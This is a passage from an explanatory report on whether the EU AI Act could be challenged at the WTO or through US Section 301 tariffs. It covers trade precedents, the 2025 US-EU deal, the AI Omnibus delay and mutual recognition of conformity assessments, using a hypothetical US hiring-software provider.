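She also objects that the EU bases its maximum fines on a company's worldwide turnover. Microsoft expected about $13 billion a year from AI, less than 5% of its $281.7 billion revenue, but the maximum fine would be based on all of it. This is a fair point about diversified companies, but it applies equally to European ones such as Siemens. The 7% maximum she mentions is for banned practices. For breaches of the high-risk duties, the maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. Rankwell could be fined at most €360,000,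 about as much as it might spend on complying, though an authority could also order it to withdraw the tool.

American companies do have a disadvantage that Nagrath's figures do not include. A German competitor of Rankwell has to do this work to sell at home and can spread the cost over all its European customers from the start. Rankwell does it only for its exports, which may be a small part of its sales in the first few years. The disadvantage will be far greater for Rankwell than for Microsoft, which already sells a great deal in Europe.

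## Could the EU AI Act be challenged at the WTO?

Only governments can bring cases at the WTO, so Rankwell would have to persuade the US government to sue the EU. A complaint against the whole AI Act would probably fail, although a few of its provisions look vulnerable. The result would also depend on whether software counts as a good or a service, which governments have left unsettled since the 1990s.

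### A good, a service or both?

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, and the TBT Agreement adds more detailed rules on how governments regulate them. Both apply to every product. The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services, but it requires a government to keep its market open only for services the government has listed in a schedule of commitments.

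Robots are easy to classify under trade law. In *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, Sekine treats a self-driving car or a robot receptionist as a good because the AI crosses the border inside a physical object.

Downloaded software is harder to classify as a good or a service. A company can sell the same navigation program in a dedicated device or as a phone app, just as a record company can sell a song on a CD or as a file. According to Sekine, the EU is among the governments that would apply GATS to such services even when they arrive in a physical product. WTO members began a work programme on electronic commerce in 1998 to settle the question, but IISD's *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence* notes that they were still negotiating 25 years later.

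Rankwell's tool runs on servers in the United States, and German recruiters log in through a browser. Nothing physical crosses the border, so GATS is the natural agreement to apply. This is not certain, though, because *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade* describes the classification of generative AI as unresolved.

The EU would look inconsistent if it now told a WTO panel that the TBT Agreement did not apply to the AI Act, because it wrote the Act as a product law with CE marking and notified the draft under that agreement. The notification form has a field for the products a measure covers, though what a member enters there would not bind a panel. Da Fonseca Azevedo reports that the EU entered a general heading for information technology from a catalogue of standards, while Kenya filed its code of practice for AI under the customs code for electrical machinery.

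A complaining government would probably invoke all three agreements. In a 1997 case about bananas, the Appellate Body held that a measure can fall under both GATT and GATS if it affects trade in goods and services.

### Does the act regulate products?

Even for a physical product such as a robot, the TBT Agreement's main tests apply only if the AI Act is a technical regulation. The Appellate Body has held that a technical regulation must apply to an identifiable product, lay down characteristics of that product, and be mandatory. In *EC–Seal Products*, it reversed the panel's finding that the EU's seal regime met the second condition.

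In 2009 the EU banned the sale of seal products because many Europeans considered commercial seal hunts cruel, but it exempted products from hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities. Canada and Norway challenged the ban at the WTO. The panel found that the ban was a technical regulation because it laid down product characteristics, but the Appellate Body reversed that finding in 2014. Whether a shop could sell a sealskin coat depended mainly on who had hunted the seal and why, which is not a characteristic of the coat. A rule on production methods can also be a technical regulation, but only if the methods are closely enough connected to the product's characteristics. The Appellate Body left open whether the seal ban was such a rule, noting that drawing the line raised "important systemic issues".

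Some of the AI Act's rules fit these tests better than others. Automatic logging and a control that lets recruiters overrule a ranking are features of the software. The duty to use representative training data concerns how a company makes its product, but it is closely connected to the product itself because the data directly affect how the software ranks people. The ban on social scoring is more like the seal ban, because it depends largely on what someone does with the software. Da Fonseca Azevedo also cites a recent palm oil case in which the panel treated a fuel's status as "renewable" as a product characteristic. That reasoning would help a government argue that the act's requirements for a safe AI system are product characteristics too.

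If a panel decided that the TBT Agreement did not cover some of the bans, GATT would still apply to those bans where they affected goods. GATT forbids treating imports less favourably than domestic products, but it makes exceptions, including for measures necessary to protect public morals. The seal ban qualified for this exception in principle, but failed because the EU had designed the indigenous exemption in a way that, in practice, helped the Inuit of Greenland far more than those of Canada. The EU rewrote the exemption in 2015 and kept the ban.

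### Does it favour European companies?

Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement forbids technical regulations that treat imports less favourably than similar domestic products. *US–Clove Cigarettes* shows how a rule can fail this test without mentioning foreign goods. In 2009 the United States banned flavoured cigarettes because they attract young smokers. The ban covered clove cigarettes, nearly all of them from Indonesia, but exempted menthol cigarettes, nearly all of them made by American companies.

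The Appellate Body ruled for Indonesia in 2012, finding that clove and menthol cigarettes were similar products and that both appealed to young people. A rule is still allowed to hurt imports more than domestic goods if the difference stems entirely from a legitimate regulatory distinction. The United States argued that a menthol ban would leave millions of smokers with withdrawal symptoms and create a black market. The Appellate Body was not persuaded, because those smokers could still get nicotine from ordinary cigarettes.

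The AI Act gives Rankwell and a German competitor almost the same duties. Rankwell pays more because it also has to comply with American rules, which the EU did not write. Only foreign providers must appoint an authorised representative, but the EU can justify this requirement on the grounds that its inspectors have little power over a company in Denver.

The transition rule is the closest parallel to the menthol exemption. It exempts hiring tools launched before December 2027, largely because they are already in use. If the exempt tools were mostly European and the later ones mostly foreign, the United States would have a serious argument under Article 2.1. But American companies already supply much of Europe's AI, so many of them would benefit from the exemption. The complaint's success would depend on market figures for each kind of tool.

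Winning might not achieve much either. Indonesia and the United States settled their dispute in 2014, and the American ban on clove cigarettes stayed.

### Is it stricter than necessary?

The food cases are least useful as precedents on this question. The EU lost the beef case because it had no suitable risk assessment, which the SPS Agreement requires and the TBT Agreement does not. Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement instead prohibits regulations that restrict trade more than necessary for a legitimate objective. Its list of objectives is open-ended, so protecting people from discrimination can qualify.

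The complaining government must prove its case, usually by proposing another measure that restricts trade less, is reasonably available and achieves the objective equally well. Indonesia also tried this against the flavour ban, but lost because it gave the panel a long list of alternatives without showing that they would reduce youth smoking as much.

The United States could propose something like Colorado's new law, which requires notices and explanations for job applicants instead of proof before sale. Courts would punish discrimination, which EU law already forbids. The EU's own conduct would support this argument, because it postponed its requirements for hiring software by 16 months and will exempt tools already on the market. This suggests that it does not see unassessed hiring software as an urgent danger.

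The EU would answer that an explanation given to one rejected applicant cannot reveal a pattern across thousands. An applicant may never suspect that the software lowered her score because of a gap in her employment, and she would struggle to prove it without the provider's test results and logs. The EU could add that it lets Rankwell assess its own tool, which is about the mildest form of proof it could require before sale. The EU seems to have the stronger argument on hiring software, because enforcement after the fact works poorly when victims cannot see the harm.

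Neither side could measure the difference in protection between the two systems. Suppose a tool shortlists 30% of male applicants and 24% of female applicants. It would just pass a rule of thumb that American agencies adopted in 1978, because the women's rate is four-fifths of the men's. The AI Act sets no threshold, so a panel would have no agreed scale for comparing the two systems. This uncertainty would help the EU under Article 2.2, because the United States would have to show that its alternative protects applicants equally well.

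The Appellate Body has also been reluctant to demand scientific proof for moral aims. In the seal case, Canada argued that the EU had to show an actual risk to public morals. The Appellate Body replied that methods for assessing health risks help little in identifying what a society considers right or wrong. Fundamental rights are not identical to public morals, but a panel would probably be just as cautious about ruling on how much discrimination the EU should tolerate.

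The EU has another possible defence in Article 2.5, which presumes that a regulation creates no unnecessary obstacle to trade if it accords with relevant international standards. Da Fonseca Azevedo thinks the AI Act might benefit from this presumption. However, she also cites a panel's finding, in a case about plain tobacco packaging, that the presumption covers only the objectives Article 2.2 explicitly names. It could therefore help defend the act's safety rules, but not those whose only purpose is to protect fundamental rights.

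### International standards and foreign tests

In *EC–Sardines*, Peru used Article 2.4, the duty to base regulations on relevant international standards, to win better access to the European market. EU law allowed only one species, found mainly in European waters, to be sold as preserved sardines, but Peru exported a related species from the Pacific. The Codex standard allowed related species to be sold under a qualified name, such as "Pacific sardines".

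The Appellate Body ruled for Peru in 2002, reasoning that a regulation cannot be based on a standard it contradicts. Peru had to prove that the Codex standard would achieve the EU's aim of not misleading shoppers. Peru did so, partly because the evidence did not show that Europeans would mistake a tin labelled "Pacific sardines" for the European fish. The EU changed its rule in 2003.

An AI complaint would be harder to make. The SPS Agreement names the bodies whose standards count, but the TBT Agreement does not, so the two sides might first have to argue about which AI standards are relevant. Da Fonseca Azevedo describes the existing ones as largely guidelines that leave governments a lot of discretion. It is difficult to show that a law contradicts such a guideline. The sardine standard, by contrast, specified exactly what could go on the label. More precise international AI standards would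 make this kind of challenge more promising.

Articles 5 and 6 cover conformity assessment. A government may not make its procedures stricter than necessary to give it adequate confidence that products comply. Rankwell would have little reason to complain, because it assesses its own compliance. A company that sells face-recognition systems would have more reason, because it currently needs an assessment by a notified body and might already have paid an American laboratory for similar tests.

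Article 6 gives that company little help. Governments must accept foreign results "whenever possible", but only if they are satisfied that the foreign procedures offer equivalent assurance (Locks, 2023, *Digital trade in the WTO TBT Committee*). The EU could reply that an American laboratory that has never tested against the AI Act's requirements gives no such assurance. The agreement encourages governments to negotiate mutual recognition but does not oblige them to reach a deal.

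### If it is a service

Most advanced AI models reach European customers over the internet, so a dispute about them might be decided under GATS. The complaining government would first have to show that the EU had promised to open the relevant sector. The EU made broad commitments on computer services in the 1990s and narrower ones on recruitment, and it is not obvious whether Rankwell sells computer services or recruitment services. Soprana (2022), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, lists this kind of classification problem among the factors that determine how far GATS limits governments' AI policies.

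Sekine considers two articles of the WTO's services agreement (GATS) especially relevant. Article XVI forbids limits on the number of suppliers in a sector that a government has opened. In 2005 the Appellate Body treated an American ban on online gambling as such a limit, because it amounted to a quota of zero. The AI Act's bans on certain practices could violate Article XVI for the same reason. Article VI says that technical standards for services must not be more burdensome than necessary to ensure quality. Sekine thinks this could cover the act's requirement that people be able to oversee high-risk systems.

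Even if the EU broke one of these rules, it could rely on the exceptions in Article XIV, which include public morals, public order, health, safety and the privacy of personal data. A panel would weigh the importance of the EU's aim, how much the act contributes to that aim and how severely the act restricts trade, and then ask whether a less restrictive measure was reasonably available. Sekine concludes that the EU could justify the act under these exceptions. Soprana's later article, *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024), finds that the act's bans could conflict with both agreements. The two conclusions are compatible, since a government needs an exception only if it has broken a rule.

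Classification would also affect which side has the burden of proof. Under Article 2.2 of the TBT Agreement, the complaining government must show that the act is stricter than necessary, whereas under the GATS exceptions the EU would have to show that it is necessary. In a GATS case, the EU would therefore need evidence that companies' assessments make hiring fairer. That evidence cannot exist before the requirements apply in December 2027, and it would be hard to gather even then because discrimination is difficult to measure.

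### What governments have said in Geneva

The EU notified the draft act to the WTO's TBT Committee on 11 November 2021, nearly seven months after the Commission proposed it. Governments must notify draft rules that could significantly affect trade, so that others can comment while there is still time to change them. The EU told the committee that the draft set only the minimum requirements needed to protect safety and fundamental rights.

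In March 2022, China raised a specific trade concern, a formal complaint for discussion in the committee. It considered the definition of an AI system too broad and wanted the EU to drop authorities' power to demand a system's source code. The EU replied that its definition followed that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and had to be broad enough to cover future technology. It said authorities needed the source-code power to check high-risk systems and would have to give reasons. In November 2022 and during 2023, China also questioned the conformity assessment procedures and the size of the fines.

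The final act has a narrower definition than the draft, and authorities may demand source code only after other ways of checking have proved insufficient. European legislators and companies probably had more influence on both changes than China did.

Da Fonseca Azevedo describes only one complaint about the act, from China, though the United States has used the committee to challenge other European product rules. It was among the members that complained about the EU's medical device rules, which had come up at 16 committee meetings by June 2024. The WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023) lists China as the only member to object in June 2023 to the EU's proposed cybersecurity rules for digital products. In 2026 China also criticized European cybersecurity policy in the WTO's services council, according to Third World Network.

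Such complaints rarely become formal disputes. By July 2024, governments had notified about 54,600 measures under the TBT Agreement and raised 835 concerns, but only 11 disputes had led to rulings on the agreement. Supporters of the committee can read this as a sign that talking works, but Da Fonseca Azevedo finds its discussions of digital rules superficial. Governments settle many concerns privately, so outsiders cannot tell what anyone conceded.

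The committee has continued to discuss AI in general terms. Bahamas Trade Info's *Committee reviews work on transparency, discusses AI, semiconductors, metrology in trade* (2025) reports that it held a session on AI as an intangible product in June 2023 and, in October 2025, was preparing another on emerging technologies. The European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026) proposes a WTO working group on AI. It also calls for the Commission to use the TBT Agreement to stop differences between AI laws from becoming unjustified barriers, but says the EU must keep its own law.

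### A ruling that might never take effect

A WTO panel's report becomes binding once the members adopt it, which happens almost automatically unless one of the parties appeals. An appealed report cannot be adopted until the Appellate Body rules, and it has been unable to do so since December 2019. It needs three members to hear a case and now has none, because the United States has blocked all new appointments. The loser can therefore block adoption by appealing, which trade lawyers call appealing into the void, and the winner then cannot get the WTO's permission to retaliate.

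On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. It was the group's 102nd such proposal, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026), and the United States again refused. The United States accuses the Appellate Body of inventing rights and duties that governments never agreed to, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

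If the United States won a case against the AI Act, the EU could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which cannot hear appeals because the United States has blocked appointments to it. The EU usually presents itself as a defender of WTO rulings, but it made such an appeal in August 2020, in a dispute with Russia about anti-dumping duties.

China, which has complained about the act in Geneva, could obtain a binding ruling against it, while the United States could not be sure of one. This is because China and the EU both belong to the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, whose members agree to send appeals to arbitrators and accept the result. In July 2025 arbitrators under this arrangement ruled largely in the EU's favour in a dispute about Chinese court orders on technology patents.

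This could change if governments agreed to make panel reports final, an option they discussed in October 2026. A final ruling would at least let the United States seek permission to retaliate if the EU kept the offending rule. Without one, the United States would have to impose tariffs under its own trade law, such as Section 301, without the WTO's approval.

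## Can tariffs make Europe change its AI rules?

Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate a foreign practice, decide whether it is unfair and put duties on the other country's goods. These duties could far exceed the $116.8 million a year that the WTO allowed in the beef dispute. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so one extra percentage point of duty on all of them would cost about €5.3 billion a year if trade did not shrink. So far, though, the US government has aimed its threats mainly at other European digital laws, and the recent changes to the AI Act seem to have had mostly European causes.

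### From complaint to tariff

The Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) sets out the procedure. The US Trade Representative (USTR) can start a case itself, or any interested person can petition it, in which case it has 45 days to decide whether to investigate. It must publish a notice, request talks with the foreign government and let the public comment. In a current case about German medicine prices, which began on 18 June 2026, USTR accepted comments until 10 August and scheduled a hearing for 22 September.

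If USTR then finds that the practice violates a trade agreement, or is "unjustifiable" and burdens US commerce, it must act. If it finds only that the practice is "unreasonable or discriminatory" and burdens US commerce, it can choose whether to act. A complaint about AI rules would probably take this discretionary route, because a practice can be unreasonable under the statute without breaking any agreement. The statute also defines commerce to include services and investment, so it would hardly matter here whether Rankwell's hiring tool is a good or a service, though that could decide a WTO case.

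The remedy can be a tariff or another import restriction, the withdrawal of trade concessions, or a binding agreement in which the foreign government ends the practice or pays compensation. The action lapses after four years unless someone asks USTR to continue it. USTR normally has 12 months to reach a finding. It took only 82 days in a case about goods made with forced labour, and the tariffs took effect hours after the final announcement, according to Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026).

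USTR investigates and decides its own Section 301 cases, unlike a government that complains to the WTO. American courts can still intervene, and two small businesses sued over the forced-labour tariffs on 24 July 2026, the day the tariffs took effect.

Section 301 and WTO dispute settlement used to work together. USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* includes the beef dispute, opened in March 1999, and the duties on Roquefort followed only after WTO arbitrators had set a limit on retaliation. From 1995 until 2017 the United States used Section 301 mainly to prepare WTO cases. The first Trump administration then used it to put tariffs on about $370 billion of Chinese imports without the WTO's approval. A WTO panel ruled against those tariffs in 2020, but the United States blocked the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which no longer had enough members to hear cases. The EU could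 expect the same result if it challenged American tariffs over the AI Act.

### A deal that each side reads differently

President Trump and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen agreed on the outline of a trade deal on 27 July 2025, and the two sides published a joint statement on 21 August. The United States capped its tariffs on most EU goods at 15%, and the EU promised to abolish its own tariffs on American industrial goods.

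The two sides also committed to "address unjustified digital trade barriers", but made only two specific promises under this heading. The EU would not introduce network usage fees, which European telecoms companies want to charge services such as Netflix and YouTube for heavy traffic, and neither side would put customs duties on electronic transmissions. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. The statement covered cars and conformity assessment, but did not mention the AI Act.

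The word "unjustified" left room for disagreement. The Commission regards its digital laws as justified and insisted that they had never been part of the negotiation. In December 2025, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer described the agreement in more specific terms than the published statement uses, saying it contained "language about no discrimination against US digital actors" and about fair treatment (Bloomberg Government, *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal*, 2025).

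Greer spoke a few days after the EU fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under its law on online content. On 16 December USTR threatened to use "every tool at its disposal" if such treatment continued, including fees or restrictions on foreign services (MacRumors' *Trump Administration Threatens Retaliation Over EU's DMA and DSA Enforcement* (2025)). It named European companies that it said had long enjoyed free access to the American market. They included the software company SAP, the logistics group DHL and Mistral AI, France's best-known developer of AI models, according to Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*. A tariff on goods would barely affect Mistral, but a restriction on services could cut it off from American customers.

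The EU gave final approval to its side of the deal on 25 June 2026, in a modified form (Law360, *EU Implements US Trade Deal, With Safeguards*). The European Parliament had insisted on protective clauses in case the United States broke its promises. On 26 June, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that were planning new digital taxes (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*).

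On 23 July the Commission fined Google €890 million after finding that the company unfairly favoured its own search services and stopped app developers from directing customers to offers outside its app store. The next day Trump announced a formal investigation of the EU's trade practices, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He wrote that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" and that he expected a substantial tariff "at the earliest possible moment" (Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine*). The Commission welcomed his call for dialogue but said it would preserve its regulatory "autonomy", according to Euronews' *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine* (2026).

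### Has the investigation begun?

USTR does not appear to have opened an investigation into the EU's digital rules. In August, Covington described one only as something USTR might initiate. The Congressional Research Service lists six investigations opened between the start of Trump's second term and October 2026, and none concerns those rules. There is no sign of a formal notice since then.

A new investigation would take months, but Trump could revive one from his first term. In 2019 and 2020 USTR investigated digital services taxes in 11 jurisdictions and found that some discriminated against American companies. It suspended the resulting tariffs to allow time for international tax talks, which later stalled. Reviving that case would let USTR act faster against taxes, but its findings do not cover the EU's AI rules.

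A government can use the threat of an investigation in bargaining before it opens one. In October Penfrat (2026), a digital-rights campaigner, quoted a POLITICO report that the United States had again warned it would not lower its tariffs on European steel and various other goods unless Brussels relaxed its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act, the law behind the Google fine. The Commission passed the message on to the member states and declined to comment publicly.

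### The overcapacity tariff is a separate case

USTR reached a Section 301 finding against the EU on 25 November 2026, but it concerned manufacturing. USTR (2026) determined that the policies of 14 economies had led to "structural excess capacity", where factories produce more than the market would support, and had thereby burdened American commerce. It proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods and is accepting comments until 5 January 2027 (Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026)).

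The new tariffs are mainly meant to replace lost revenue and leverage. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the broad tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers law, and *U.S. Targets China, EU with New Tariffs Citing Overcapacity* (Bramwell, 2026) describes the new ones as part of his effort to restore them. The proposed rate for the EU matches the cap in the 2025 deal, according to *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒* (冯, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. European goods already face a 10% tariff from the forced-labour case. USTR indicated earlier that the two tariffs together would stay within the agreed limits, in which case most EU goods would face a total tariff of 15%.

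The Commission told the United States to respect the cap and rejected the claim that Europe has overcapacity (Gaveas, *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ*, 2026). Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, called the findings absurd and accused Trump of using tariffs to extract more concessions. USTR plans a hearing on 25 January, so the tariff may not take effect until February or March. Steel and aluminium face separate duties, which have reached 50%, according to Euronews (*EU-US trade deal under pressure as steel tariffs hit 50%*, 2026).

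Repealing the AI Act would not address the overcapacity finding, because USTR's complaint against the EU concerns matters such as large-scale export financing. The case could even weaken American leverage over digital rules. If European exporters have to pay a 15% tariff regardless of EU technology policy, the United States can gain concessions only by threatening to raise tariffs above the cap or offering to lower them below it.

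### What the United States objects to

American complaints about European digital policy cover several laws with different purposes.

| European measure | What it does | Main American pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Markets Act | Limits how the largest platforms can use their power over rivals and customers | Announcement of an investigation in July 2026; warning about steel tariffs |
| Digital Services Act | Makes platforms deal with illegal content and other risks | Threat against European service companies in December 2025 |
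| National digital services taxes | Tax some of the revenue of large online companies | Threat of a 100% tariff in June 2026 |
| AI Act | Regulates AI systems and models | Diplomatic objections, but no known tariff threat aimed specifically at it |

The pattern goes back to February 2025, early in Trump's second term, when he ordered a review of foreign digital taxes and regulation. The White House fact sheet on the order singled out the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act (Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025)). The Next Web's *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* reports that the lawmakers who called for an investigation in July 2026 chose the same two laws. So far these laws, unlike the AI Act, have led to large fines on well-known American companies.

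*The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from the partly industry-funded think tank ITIF, also focuses on the Digital Markets Act. It recommends investigating the law if talks fail, and quotes Greer as saying in April 2026 that the two sides were discussing it "really for the first time ever".

USTR has objected for years, in its annual report on foreign trade barriers, to the EU's system of product standards and conformity assessment, partly because European standards bodies give American companies little say and partly because exporters often have to use testers inside the EU. This complaint fits the AI Act better, since the act relies on the same system. But the complaint is much older than the act and applies equally to machinery and electrical goods.

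The clearest official objection to the AI rules themselves came in April 2025, when the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing its draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The Commission still published the final code that July, and the duties it supports took effect in August as planned.

The AI Act could easily become a bigger target. Trump announced the investigation one day after the Google fine, and the December threat came less than two weeks after the fine on X. If the Commission imposes a large fine on OpenAI, Google or Anthropic under the AI Act, it should probably expect a similar response.

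### Did American pressure produce the AI Omnibus?

The Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules on 19 November 2025, three months after the joint statement with the United States. This looked suspicious because in July a Commission spokesman had ruled out any pause. Shortly before the proposal, the Financial Times quoted a senior EU official as saying that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the AI Act and other digital laws. Five days after the proposal, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told European ministers that they needed to reconsider their digital rules if they wanted lower steel tariffs.

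The Commission denies giving in to Washington. It had faced the same accusation in February 2025, when it dropped a planned AI liability law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said then that the aim was to make Europe more competitive, and the Commission gave the same reason for the Omnibus.

There is good evidence for a European explanation of the delay. The harmonised standards, due in 2025, were far from ready when the Commission proposed it. The Commission could have issued its own temporary specifications, but these would also have taken time. Some delay was therefore likely even without American pressure.

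Political support for a delay had also been growing in Europe. In September 2024, two months before Trump's election, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi published a report on European competitiveness for the Commission. He blamed weak growth partly on overlapping regulation, and counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators of digital networks. A year later he called for pausing the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood.

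In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the main obligations. Germany and France backed a 12-month delay the day before the Commission made its proposal. American technology companies were lobbying for relief too, but the Commission could hardly have ignored this many European companies and the EU's two largest member states.

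The content of the Omnibus is also hard to explain as a concession to Washington. In its letter of April 2025, the United States had criticised the code for general-purpose models, most of whose leading developers are American, yet the Omnibus did not postpone the obligations for those models. It relaxed the rules for high-risk systems instead. Its special treatment of machinery had been a priority for German manufacturers, and its new ban on nudifier apps followed a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI.

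American pressure may still have contributed to the delay, by strengthening officials who already wanted one or by making the Commission propose it sooner. Outsiders cannot rule this out, because much of the discussion was private and the Commission would have good reason not to admit it. But the late standards and the European campaign for a pause are enough to explain the delay. American pressure also does not explain why the Omnibus helped machinery makers and left the rules for general-purpose models unchanged.

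A dispute over sustainability rules followed a similar course. In the August 2025 statement, the EU promised to try to keep its laws on environmental and human-rights standards in supply chains from unduly restricting transatlantic trade. It later narrowed those laws, but Euronews' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc* (2026) attributes this to pressure from businesses and reports that the United States thought the changes did not go far enough. Here too, American officials and European lobbyists both wanted narrower laws, and the EU narrowed them roughly as far as its own companies and governments wanted.

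The EU has resisted most firmly on the issues where the United States has pushed hardest. In September 2025 the EU's trade commissioner reportedly held up a fine on Google because of the tariff negotiations, but the Commission imposed the €2.95 billion fine a few days later. It went on to fine X, and Google again, despite repeated threats. This suggests that tariffs can more easily change when the Commission enforces a law than what the law requires. With AI, the Commission could respond to pressure by opening fewer investigations into American developers or taking longer over them, and nobody outside the Commission would be able to tell whether tariffs were the reason.

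### What smaller partners have accepted

Other governments have given way. Canada announced in June 2025 that it would repeal its digital services tax, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. About three-quarters of Canada's goods exports go to the United States, compared with roughly a fifth of the EU's exports to countries outside the bloc. The EU can also retaliate on a larger scale. It approved tariffs on €93 billion of American goods before the 2025 deal, then suspended them.

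Several countries have gone further in reciprocal trade agreements, in which the United States offered limits on its new tariffs or exemptions from them. Malaysia and Cambodia signed the first of these in October 2025, and Argentina announced the outline of another the following month. Argentina agreed to admit American goods that comply with US or international standards without further conformity assessment. It also agreed to accept cars built to American safety and emissions rules, and medicines and medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

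For an American exporter, this is better than a mutual recognition agreement because Argentina accepts the product as built for the American market. The exporter avoids the cost of adapting the product and most of the cost of proving that it complies. The acceptance of standards is largely one-way, despite the name "reciprocal", and Argentine manufacturers do not gain the right to sell in the United States under Argentine rules. In return for accepting American standards, Argentina gets better tariff treatment. That bargain became less attractive when the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that many of these agreements were meant to reduce, although the administration has been rebuilding them under Section 301.

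These agreements do not appear to contain a general promise to accept American AI rules, but they cover some AI indirectly. A country that accepts FDA authorisations also accepts them for a scanner whose software uses AI to look for tumours, and the broader promise on American goods could cover an industrial robot. Some agreements also forbid digital taxes or discrimination against American digital services, which could limit a partner's future AI laws. But such a clause would not exempt Rankwell from rules that apply equally to local companies.

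This model would be hard to extend to most high-risk AI because the United States has no federal approval for foreign governments to accept. If the EU accepted an FDA decision about a medical device, an American review would still protect European patients. Hiring software gets no comparable federal review, so one-sided acceptance would amount to dropping the EU's requirement for proof before sale.

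European companies would also object. Rankwell could sell its tool in Munich without checking its data for bias under the AI Act, while a German competitor would still have to check. China could complain too, because the TBT Agreement forbids governments from treating one member's products less favourably than similar products from another. To avoid both problems, the EU would have to relax the rule for everyone, and Parliament and the member states would have to vote for the change.

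## Could the EU and the United States recognise each other's AI tests and certificates?

A mutual recognition agreement (MRA) would require a smaller concession from the EU than Argentina made in accepting American products one-sidedly, because European rules would stay as they are. An American laboratory would test a product against EU law, and the EU would accept the result. The two sides signed an MRA covering six sectors in 1998, but it has never operated in more than three at once. For AI, an MRA would help only a few kinds of company, because providers assess most high-risk systems themselves, so those systems have no certificate to recognise.

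### Accepting a certificate or accepting a rule

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) between the European Community (now the EU) and the United States covers certificates but does not change either side's rules. An authority in the exporting country proposes a laboratory, and the importing side has 60 days to respond. It can refuse if it has documented evidence that the laboratory is not competent. The exporting country must keep auditing its laboratories, and the importing side can still take an unsafe product off the market.

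Recognising the rules themselves goes much further, because a company can then export the product it already sells at home. In *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016) found that only the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand do this for goods in general.

The European version goes back to a 1979 court case about Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur. German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25% alcohol, and Cassis had only 15 to 20%. The EU's Court of Justice held that Germany could not keep out a drink lawfully sold in France without a good reason, such as protecting public health. The French producer did not have to change its recipe to meet the German rule.

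Australia and New Zealand apply the same principle to any good that may legally be sold in either country. They assume their laws aim at similar levels of safety, and they list exceptions, which include many of the riskier products, such as medicines, hazardous chemicals, road vehicles and gas appliances. Correia de Brito and colleagues doubt that other countries could easily copy the arrangement, because it depends on similar legal systems, incomes and culture.

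Where a product's risks are serious, the EU also usually writes common requirements before relying on mutual recognition, as it did in the AI Act. It did not let France and Germany keep separate rules on high-risk AI and recognise each other's, so it is unlikely to offer that arrangement to the United States. For hiring software, most American states have no specific rule that the EU could recognise.

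### How the 1998 agreement turned out

Business leaders on both sides campaigned hard for the agreement, and some estimates of the savings exceeded $1.5 billion. The US Trade Representative expected manufacturers to save up to 10% of the cost of delivering exports to Europe, according to the trade magazine MD+DI. The results varied greatly by sector.

| Sector | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
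| Telecoms equipment | In operation since December 2000 | Shared international standards and willing regulators |
| Electromagnetic compatibility | In operation since December 2000 | Same as for telecoms |
| Recreational boats | In operation from 2000 to 2006 | The EU added noise and emission rules that the agreement did not cover |
| Electrical safety | Never in operation | The American regulator insisted on checking European laboratories itself |
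| Medical devices | Never in operation, given up in 2003 | Different approval systems and a reluctant American regulator |
| Inspections of medicine factories | In operation since November 2017 | New legal powers and years of joint audits |

Electromagnetic compatibility means that a device does not disturb other equipment with stray signals and is not disturbed by theirs. Laboratories can measure this precisely, and telecoms companies already wanted common standards so that their equipment would work together. By June 2001 the United States had designated 23 laboratories for telecoms and 43 for electromagnetic compatibility. Guinea and colleagues more recently counted 46 American bodies that can certify for the EU market and 74 European bodies that can certify for the American market.

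The electrical safety part of the agreement failed because of a dispute over who should check the laboratories. American exporters hardly needed the agreement, since the EU already let manufacturers declare their own ordinary electrical goods safe. European exporters needed it because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety in American workplaces, required their goods to be approved by a laboratory it had accepted.

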